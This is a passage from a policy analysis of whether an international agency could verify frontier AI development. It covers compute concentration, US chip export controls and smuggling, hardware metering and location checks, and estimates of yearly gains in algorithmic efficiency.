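Hausenloy and colleagues described the frontier in 2023 as "a handful of U.S.-based AI companies". That is still roughly right for the very top, but more than half of the wider list is now Chinese. Belfield's estimate of five to ten companies was close, though neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek was ever one of "the biggest companies in the world". Every developer on the list is American or Chinese. Mistral, the strongest European developer in Stanford HAI's March 2026 comparison, scored 1,416 on Arena, compared with 1,503 for the leader.

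The list also changes quickly. In early 2025 Kumar and Manning named xAI, Inflection and Mistral as newcomers at the frontier, but only xAI appears in the table. An agency would have to review its list at least once a year.

### How concentrated the frontier still is

The cost of staying at the top has grown so much that few companies can afford it. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimated that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic had spent $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

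China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch. Some of them belong to large groups that can pay for AI from other businesses, so they could spend more than their AI revenue. But a company like Moonshot would find it hard to match Anthropic's quarterly bill.

Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. These are its median estimates of what the five largest American developers used at the end of 2025:

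| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI believes that no other developer had more compute than these five in 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI (2026) said it started with American companies because it knew them best, and described the leading Chinese labs as globally competitive but with fewer resources.

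Current building plans would widen the gap. Capital expenditure by the largest cloud companies quadrupled between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, nearly as much as OpenAI used across all its sites at the end of 2025. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

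The companies with the most compute have also set most of the capability records. When Artificial Analysis launched version 4 of its index in January 2026, OpenAI led with 50 points, followed by Anthropic with 49 and Google with 48, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. The same three still held the top places in November. OpenAI led Epoch's capability index in September, two points ahead of Anthropic. On Arena, Anthropic led in March and Google in November.

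Stanford HAI described the same period as one of convergence. It found that the top four companies on Arena were within 25 points of one another in March 2026, compared with 97 a year earlier, and that American and Chinese models had traded places at the top several times since early 2025. Both descriptions can be true, since a few companies can set nearly all the records while several others stay close behind at much lower cost. The agency could concentrate on the record-setters if it wanted to cap the growth of frontier capability, but to restrict a particular dangerous capability it would soon have to supervise the others as well.

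### Which developers could an agency have known about in advance?

A short list of developers helps only if the agency can draw it up before the models come out. Epoch's search for models above 10²⁵ FLOP shows how much an outside observer can learn without legal powers. Epoch first checked recent releases from seven companies known to have enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. Six of them had a model on the final list, as did six other developers: Anthropic, Aramco, Huawei, Inflection, Mistral and Zhipu. To catch developers like these, Epoch briefly checked organisations already in its database and looked for high scores on public leaderboards.

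Anthropic was well known, so its absence from the first group matters little. Relying on leaderboards is a bigger problem, because a model appears on them only after its developer has released it or let others test it. By then it is too late for an agency to inspect the training run.

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 came as a surprise, even though the company had been publishing models for some time. Leading American technology stocks temporarily lost more than $1 trillion in value after the release, according to Stanford HAI. Epoch estimates that an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2, was trained with 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the licensing threshold that Trager and colleagues suggested in 2023. An agency using that threshold would probably have been in contact with DeepSeek before R1, but one using the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP might not have been. Zhipu would have come to the agency's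 attention under either threshold, because Epoch estimates that its GLM-4 used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Other developers would have been harder to anticipate from their past releases. Xiaomi, Tencent and Thinking Machines Lab were not among the 20 organisations that Stanford HAI listed for their notable models in 2025, but all three were in Arena's top 30 for web development by November 2026. The agency would have heard of Tencent and of Xiaomi, which makes phones, but it would have had no reason to send inspectors.

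Data centre construction gives the earliest warning, because a site that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build. Epoch AI follows such projects through satellite images and building permits. This works well for the largest sites, but it doesn't show who will use them. SpaceX, for example, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Epoch has also concluded that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. Its median estimates for the five large American developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, while Stanford HAI put the world's total at 17.1 million.

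A smaller run could easily go unnoticed among all those chips. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Under the assumptions used earlier for Meta's cluster, about 14,500 H100s could complete a run a tenth that size in 100 days. Those chips provide less than a thousandth of the world's AI computing capacity, so inspectors would need cloud companies to report what their customers were doing.

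Even when the developers are known, outsiders know less and less about what they train. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their largest systems. Epoch rated its compute estimates as "high-precision" for nine of the 33 models on its list, and none of the nine came from those three companies.

This secrecy makes a relative threshold hard to set, because it depends on the size of the largest run. If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4 in 2025, someone would have trained a model with about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the middle of 2026, and the threshold should have risen to match. Either growth has slowed or a developer has broken the record without announcing it. An agency could find out which only if the leading developers had to report their training runs.

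## Can control of chips still control AI development?

If leading developers have to report their own training runs, an agency needs a way to check the reports, and the chips are the obvious place to start. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) made the fullest case for using chips this way. Its co-authors include Belfield and Trager, who have each made their own proposal for an agency.

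The case for controlling chips rests on four properties of computing power, or compute. Compute is detectable, because large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. It is excludable, because a supplier can physically keep chips from a buyer, which is much harder with data, algorithms or trained models. It is quantifiable, because people can measure and report it. Its supply is also concentrated. A few companies dominate chip design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits, which makes each step a chokepoint.

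Sastry and colleagues thought governments could use these properties to see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets the resources for it, and enforce rules. People often treat the first two as the same. Export controls are meant to deny resources to a rival, while an inspectorate mainly needs to see who is developing advanced AI. A government can keep most chips from another country without knowing where the rest have gone.

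### What export controls have kept from China

The United States first imposed broad limits on sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the controls, said they were meant to restrict China's ability to buy and make advanced chips. The first limits applied to chips above a certain performance level, and designers such as Nvidia responded with chips that fell just below it. According to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*, officials extended the controls a year later to cover those chips, some Middle Eastern countries, and Chinese companies' operations abroad.

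In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. In May, days before the rule took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, but it didn't formally rescind the rule until November 2026.

During those 18 months, Chinese companies could rent computing time on chips they could not buy, for example to train a model in Malaysia. The 2023 rules barred exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but they did not expressly mention data centres that kept the chips and sold computing time. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* described how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips as demand in China fell.

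Washington then also relaxed the ban on sales. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip two generations behind its newest line, to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case in January. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* listed conditions including independent testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers.

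By May the department had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100 and more memory, so these licences covered at least that many H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Epoch AI estimated Meta was using at the end of 2025. The department was still refusing much of what companies requested. Alibaba asked for roughly 950,000 chips and got approval for 75,000. Tencent got approval for 150,000, according to Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, which drew on the same records.

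Few of these chips seem to have reached mainland China. In July a senior Commerce official told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then the Chinese government was also restricting them. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reported that several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 chips each, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter.

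Nvidia's accounts cast some doubt on the larger number, 600,000 chips. The company reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 2026. For 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of the usual price. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of those sales or the count is too high. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, but it did not publicly explain why.

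At the speeds assumed earlier for Meta's cluster, 10,000 H200s would reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days, but would need about four years to match the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4. The controls, together with Beijing's own restrictions, have therefore kept legally imported chips scarce enough to slow a Chinese developer at the frontier, but have not stopped any large Chinese company from training a model that an agency might want to inspect.

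### Closing the rental route

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, treats remote use of a chip more like ownership. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. A data centre also needs a licence if it takes on such customers after receiving the chips. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for American companies.

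"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second and so scores about 16,000:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

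That is close to the roughly 800 chips that could reach the European threshold in a year, so the American rule regulates access to hardware at nearly the same scale as the AI Act regulates models.

The new rule may also help an inspector. To comply, data centres have to find out who owns and controls their customers, which few had to do before. But the information goes to the American government, so an international agency would get it only if that government chose to share it.

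The rule's effect on existing contracts is less clear. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The bureau says its 2023 rules covered such services all along, a claim Morrison Foerster called contestable.

Congress may go further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December lawmakers cleared three bills for inclusion in the annual defence package. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict chip sales to China, the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act would require exporters to verify where their chips are. None was law at the time, but Congress has passed a defence package every year for more than half a century.

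### Chips that reach China anyway

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China. On 1 December 2026 he answered questions privately, under oath, from leaders of two House committees. Afterwards Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had admitted that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China* (2026). In WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), Meeks gave a narrower account, in which Huang acknowledged that American AI chips had been diverted but didn't specifically name Nvidia's.

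Two days later, at a public Senate hearing, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with restricted Nvidia chips into China, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them.

Enforcement has been slow enough that an investigation could outlast a generation of frontier models. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro Computer in a smuggling case. In November the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries over alleged diversion. HeadTopics reported that authorities had by then been investigating Megaspeed for more than two years, and that Nvidia had stopped selling to it in June 2025. Nvidia's chief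 executive, Jensen Huang, said that as far as he knew, Megaspeed had not diverted chips.

Control through licensed sales also depends on how well the government checks buyers. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* relayed a *New York Times* investigation of one approved buyer, New Matrix, whose listed address was an empty building. Two analysts suspected that the company was a front for firms linked to a restricted investor. If they are right, the American government would have a record of the sale but not of who had the chips.

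A few thousand diverted chips would do little to help a Chinese developer catch up with Anthropic, which was using the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025, but an inspector has to worry about much smaller quantities.

### How much compute could stay hidden

Under the same assumptions, we can work out how many H100s a developer would need to complete a training run in 100 days. The power figures are based on 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers, networking and cooling. The shares are fractions of the world's AI compute, which Stanford HAI estimates at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

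| Size of training run | H100s needed | Share of world's AI compute | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU threshold) | 2,900 | 0.02% | 4 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 14,500 | 0.08% | 20 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (largest known run) | 145,000 | 0.8% | 200 MW |

If one developer held all the chips an agency had lost track of, the agency would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the world's AI compute to be sure that the developer could not match Grok 4 in 100 days. It would have to account for 99.98 per cent to rule out a training run at the European threshold. As developers install more chips, the shares in the table shrink and the agency's records must become more complete.

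Known large sites cover far less than that. Colossus 2, the largest, has less than a tenth of the world total. The five largest American developers together used about 36 per cent of it, including rented capacity. Brundage wrote in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that it might be very feasible to track the ten largest data centres, because each involves a multi-billion-dollar investment, but much harder to track the top 100, let alone the top 1,000.

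Satellites and power meters work best for monitoring the largest sites. A 200-megawatt data centre needs substations and cooling plant that are hard to disguise. Infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared site, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and inspectors can roughly estimate its computing from its energy use. But a 4-megawatt cluster looks much like any other industrial power user. Inspectors also can't use power data to distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and no published study has measured how often such monitoring would raise false alarms.

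Supply records could help with smaller sites. If almost all advanced chips come from a few factories, an agency could start from the number made and ask each owner to account for its share, as the IAEA does with nuclear material. Brundage considered chip supply chains easier to monitor than nuclear ones for this reason. The method depends on those factories cooperating and on no others making advanced chips.

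### Can China make its own?

American rules already control chips at the factory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) addressed companies that fabricate and package chips for others. If the designer of an advanced chip is not on an approved list, the factory must presume it is a restricted data-centre chip unless the factory can show otherwise. This can catch chips from companies that regulators have never heard of. The November 2026 rule reduced the ways to overcome the presumption.

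Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) described an earlier rule, from December 2024, that placed new controls on inputs to AI chips. These included chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. A country that can make AI processors still needs this memory to use them at full speed.

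Even so, China has an AI chip industry, and James reported that by August 2026 domestic chips led the Chinese market. They led partly because American controls and Beijing's import restrictions had both kept Nvidia out, and a large market share doesn't show that China makes enough chips. Alibaba's request for 950,000 older American chips suggests that it doesn't, since a company that could buy what it needed at home would have had little reason to apply for them.

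The shortage probably affects training more than everyday use. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, cited Chinese analysts who expected tighter controls to partly constrain access to advanced computing power, while demand for affordable AI services sped up the move to domestic chips. This concession is notable because state media have little reason to exaggerate the effect of American controls. The article also relayed a CNBC report that reduced access to Nvidia chips and limits on distillation could together widen the gap between leading Chinese and American models through 2027.

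Chinese developers can still train large models. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP includes one from Huawei, which designs its own AI chips. China also continues to buy chipmaking equipment. ASML, the Dutch company that makes all EUV machines, is not allowed to sell them to Chinese customers, but it expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argued that the concentration is temporary and that export controls can only prolong it for a while, because they give Chinese companies a strong incentive to develop substitutes. Sastry and colleagues had listed the same danger, which they called decoupling. Decoupling would undermine an inspectorate before it ended the American lead. A chip count based on factories elsewhere would be wrong once Chinese factories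 made a few thousand processors that nobody outside China had recorded, even if those processors were worse than Nvidia's best.

### Counting operations across many sites

Sastry and colleagues wrote that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify. That is true of a chip's peak speed, but the work a chip has done is harder to verify. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' self-reported figures and have no independent technical means of checking them.

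Counting is even harder if a developer splits a run among several sites. Developers usually keep their chips together because the chips have to exchange results constantly. In a split run, each site trains its own copy of the model on different text, and the sites then combine their changes to the parameters. For Llama 3.1 405B, one full set of changes is 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which would take 65 seconds to send over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. If the run made a million updates in 67 days, the chips would finish each update in about six seconds, then wait more than a minute for the sites to exchange changes.

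One solution is to exchange results less often. If each site made 100 updates between exchanges, its chips would work for nearly ten minutes at a time, and waiting would add only about 11 per cent to the running time. Compressing the changes would reduce the waiting further. But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can make the finished model worse, and this becomes harder to manage with more sites. The leading developers are still paying for single sites that draw a gigawatt, which suggests that scattered sites are not yet a good substitute at the frontier, although developers also use the large sites to run finished models.

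Splitting up a training run does not reduce the number of chips it needs. Matching Grok 4 in 100 days would still take 145,000 H100s, even if the developer divided them among 50 sites of 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts each. Distributed training therefore helps a developer hide what it is doing with chips it already has, but does little for a country that cannot get enough of them.

Regulators have started to allow for this. The November rule applies its 750-chip threshold to the combined total for "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources and balance their workloads as a single system. This works only if someone knows that the sites are linked.

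### Which verification tools exist

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* assessed 20 hardware mechanisms on a scale from deployable today to speculative. It found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. These are its ratings for monitoring:

| Mechanism | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' usage and billing records | Deployable now | Miss chips that developers own, and cover one provider at a time |
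| Software that recognises AI training | Deployable where the operator cooperates | Nobody has tested it systematically against deliberate evasion |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near term | A customer can divide its work among providers |
| Power monitoring | Deployable for rough detection | Cannot identify AI training by itself |
| Meters built into chips | Needs research and development | No working prototype |

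Recognition software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but many of its alerts could still be false if most computing jobs are not AI training. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 large computing jobs are AI training, and that the software misclassifies 5 per cent of those jobs and 5 per cent of the others. It would correctly flag about 48 training jobs and wrongly flag about 48 others, so an inspector would waste about half of all follow-up visits.

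Meters built into chips would solve more of the problem, because they could count operations wherever the chips were. One design places up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which deducts from a licensed allowance as the chip works. The blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100, but no single barrier would protect them all. Another design routes everything entering and leaving the chip through a separate processor in a tamper-proof case, which is easier to protect but might slow the chip down. The cheapest option would adapt counters that Nvidia already builds into the H100 for finding faults, but an owner can access those through the chip's control software.

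The taxonomy cites an estimate that metering would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. Counting from the taxonomy's publication in April 2026, metering would become widespread in late 2031 at the earliest, and possibly not until 2034. The taxonomy warns that chip manufacturing may be less concentrated by then, so that some chips would come from factories outside any agreement. Meters would also not cover chips already in use. The taxonomy recommends aiming for hardware that reveals tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, rather than hardware that nobody can tamper with.

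Checking where a chip is would be simpler than measuring how much work it does. One method is to send the chip a signal and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be no more than 1,500 kilometres away. If the signal came from Singapore, the chip could not be in mainland China. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer unless someone has copied the secret key that identifies the chip.

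The American chip industry's trade association called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia had privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account, though Huang has since told the Senate about Fleet Intelligence, a company system meant to help detect diversion.

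The Chip Security Act would give the government up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The version that the House committee passed in March does not require location signals, and *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that "periodic" audits could satisfy it instead. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, because an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can have the right chips in place that day. The IAEA's 24-hour notice under the Additional Protocol is meant to prevent this. Whatever mechanism the government chooses, a chip in Singapore can pass the test while a customer in Beijing uses it remotely.

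### What inspectors could borrow from the IAEA

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes and looked for an AI equivalent of each. The IAEA compares states' reports with inspectors' findings and checks both against other sources, such as news and trade data, so a false declaration has to fit all of this evidence to go undetected.

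Krawec discussed three tools in detail. She rated a public database of company announcements, research papers, leaks and chip shipments as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. The IAEA's version collects new material twice a day, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day checking it. Epoch AI already does part of this work for AI by listing models and data centres. Krawec gave a medium rating to voluntary reports by developers and a low rating to a confidential inventory of all the hardware in each data centre, the tool most like nuclear accounting.

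Krawec gave the low rating because no central body has the power to make data centre operators list their equipment. Engineering is a minor obstacle, since operators know what they own. Her ratings are one researcher's judgement, but this one exposes a difficulty in founding an agency. Governments will want evidence that verification works before they give an inspectorate that power, but the most useful evidence would come from inventories that only an inspectorate could require.

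### When slowing a rival makes it harder to see

Export controls can also make inspection harder. When an American company sells a chip openly, there is a record of the buyer. Controls can push buyers towards diverted chips, whose sales records are false, or towards Chinese chips, whose records, if they exist, are in China. The November rule may slow Chinese developers by stopping them from renting chips, but those were the chips that foreign data centres could most easily have monitored.

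The two aims also call for different relationships with China. The United States can deny China chips without its consent, but inspectors would need that consent to enter a Chinese data centre. Brundage argued that an inspectorate would have to convince almost everyone that it was neutral. A tracking system built to enforce American export controls would be a poor starting point for a neutral inspectorate, especially while China is responding to those controls with its own restrictions.

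An agency could still be useful with incomplete information. If governments agreed to open their ten largest data centres, inspectors could examine the sites most capable of training record-setting models. They could compare the operators' inventories with chip deliveries and check that nobody had moved hardware elsewhere. These inspections would support an agreement about the very largest training runs, but they would not be enough to verify that nobody was secretly training a model at 10²⁵ FLOP. Efficiency gains are steadily increasing what a developer can do with a run of that size.

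## How fast do efficiency gains and cheaper training lower the bar?

Training a model to a given level of capability takes less compute every year. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from about threefold to sixtyfold, so a compute threshold might stay useful for years or only for months. Suppose that a dangerous capability now requires a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The time until a smaller run is enough is:

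years = log(compute needed now ÷ compute of the smaller run) ÷ log(yearly reduction)

| Yearly reduction | Until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | Until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Until one server is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 7.5 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 20 times | 0.8 years | 1.5 years | 2.7 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 2.0 years |

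At the speeds assumed earlier for Meta's cluster, a 100-day training run would need 29,000 H100s to reach 10²⁶ FLOP and 290 to reach 10²⁴. The last column assumes a single server with eight H100s, also running for 100 days. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, an agency founded today would have several years to find and license the clusters able to train the dangerous model. If it falls sixtyfold a year, anyone with an eight-H100 server could train that model two years from now, long before chips with built-in meters could become widespread.

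### Why the estimates differ so much

Algorithmic efficiency means how little compute a given level of capability requires. To track it, researchers need the training compute, capability and release date of many models. Developers often keep training compute secret, and most benchmarks soon become too easy to distinguish the best models, so every estimate depends on strong assumptions.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 that measured how well models predict text. They started from a formula for a model's prediction error:

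error = E + A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain however large both became, and the other letters are constants. The researchers assumed that better methods have the same effect as multiplying N and D by a factor that grows exponentially over time. On that assumption, the compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Their 95 per cent interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to yearly reductions of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

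This study is the source of the widely cited estimate of threefold efficiency gains a year. It covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and excludes post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or reason through problems. It also assumes that all developers' methods are equally good at any given time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a co-author of the study conceded that this assumption is clearly false and that progress might be as much as nine times slower than the study estimated.

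Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability with benchmarks instead. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. When the same models take an old benchmark and a newer one, their scores show how much harder the newer one is, which makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. The researchers then assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

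capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of a developer's methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since each generation used one set of methods. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives:

yearly reduction = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 times

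Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it greatly change the estimated reduction. With the same rise in b, a k of 0.20 would give a reduction of about 4 times and a k of 0.12 would give 12 times. The values of k for the three Llama generations spanned that whole range. Allowing for uncertainty in b as well, Ho, Denain and colleagues could only put the reduction between 1 and 50 times.

The sixtyfold estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation whose staff study how governments could halt AI development. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the analysis found the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that score with less compute than any before them, then fitted a line through them. The compute needed to reach a given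 score fell by a median factor of 16 a year and a weighted average of about 60.

Results for individual scores ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year, with the highest based on a few models released within seven months of one another. A critic in the discussion below the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, had driven the results. When the author removed both, the average fell to 44 times but the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the objection. A criticism that is harder to answer is that developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data, so some of the measured gain is probably not a gain in capability.

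MIRI measured catch-up progress, meaning how quickly others can match an existing capability with less compute. An agency needs to know this rate because it makes no difference to an inspector whether a developer saved compute through its own research, by copying a published method or by training on a rival's outputs. Ho, Denain and colleagues' estimate is lower partly because they excluded models that relied on rivals' or larger models' outputs.

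Other evidence is closer to the low end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several estimates of threefold or fourfold gains a year, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Epoch AI's essay estimates about tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure is between 2 and 50, while MIRI's author expected twentyfold, with a range of 2 to 200. Threefold is probably too slow for catch-up progress in recent years, and sixtyfold depends on a few extreme results. A sensible planning assumption for an agency is ten to twenty times a year. At that rate, the compute needed for the capability in the example would fall to 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 months to two years.

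### Who benefits from the gains

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, described two consequences of falling training costs: more developers can afford to reach a given level of capability (the access effect), and a developer with a fixed budget can reach a higher level (the performance effect). Training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper hardware contributed to the fall in cost. Computing power per dollar doubles about every two years, so if the compute required falls threefold in a year, the cost falls about 4.2-fold.

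Imagine that a leading developer has enough chips for 10²⁶ FLOP and a smaller one has enough for 10²⁴. If efficiency improves threefold each year and both can use the new methods, the smaller developer will match today's leader in 4.2 years. By then, even without buying more chips, the leader will have a model that would have taken 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods, so the smaller developer will still be a hundredfold behind. If the leader also buys more chips, as the largest companies have done every year, the gap will widen.

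A fixed level of capability therefore comes within reach of more developers each year, while the frontier stays expensive. An agency can supervise only the largest developers and still do enough if the danger lies in having the most capable model. This might be true in cybersecurity, where a leading developer could use its best model to find and repair weaknesses before anyone with a weaker model could exploit them. Pilz and colleagues thought that overseeing large developers could address the most severe risks, "at least for a time".

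Having a better model is not enough protection if the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, as it might with a model that can help someone make a pathogen. Pilz and colleagues doubted that even a much better model could quickly find a cure for a toxic agent. Governments would then have to rely on controls outside AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Some dangerous models may never need much compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, or roughly three days on one H100. It is not a weapon, but similar tools could help design one.

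The leaders' advantage also shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. By the early 2000s, programs could read handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy, so further investment brought little benefit and others caught up. The same could happen with a harmful task once a model does it well enough.

If an agency capped frontier capability, the cap would have to cover more developers every year because of the access effect. Pilz and colleagues concluded that a long pause might need global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and that even this might not be enough.

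### Whether small developers gain as much as large ones

The estimates so far assume that a better method saves everyone the same share of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small language models with old and new methods. They mainly compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which preceded it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

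Most of the other innovations Gundlach and colleagues tested saved less than half the compute, whatever the size of the model, and the savings partly overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains together predicted a 21.7-fold gain in efficiency, but combining the methods in one model produced a 7.9-fold gain. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, compared with less than 100-fold for small models. They attributed 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

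If future gains follow this pattern, they will help large developers most, and the cost of reaching a given capability will fall more slowly for someone with a few hundred chips. Limits on compute could also slow efficiency gains. But the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about 14,000 times fewer than Llama 3.1 405B, so the result depends on a long extrapolation. The experiments also did not test improvements in training data or the reasoning methods that developers have introduced since 2023. Small developers already use transformers, so they do not have to repeat the switch from LSTMs.

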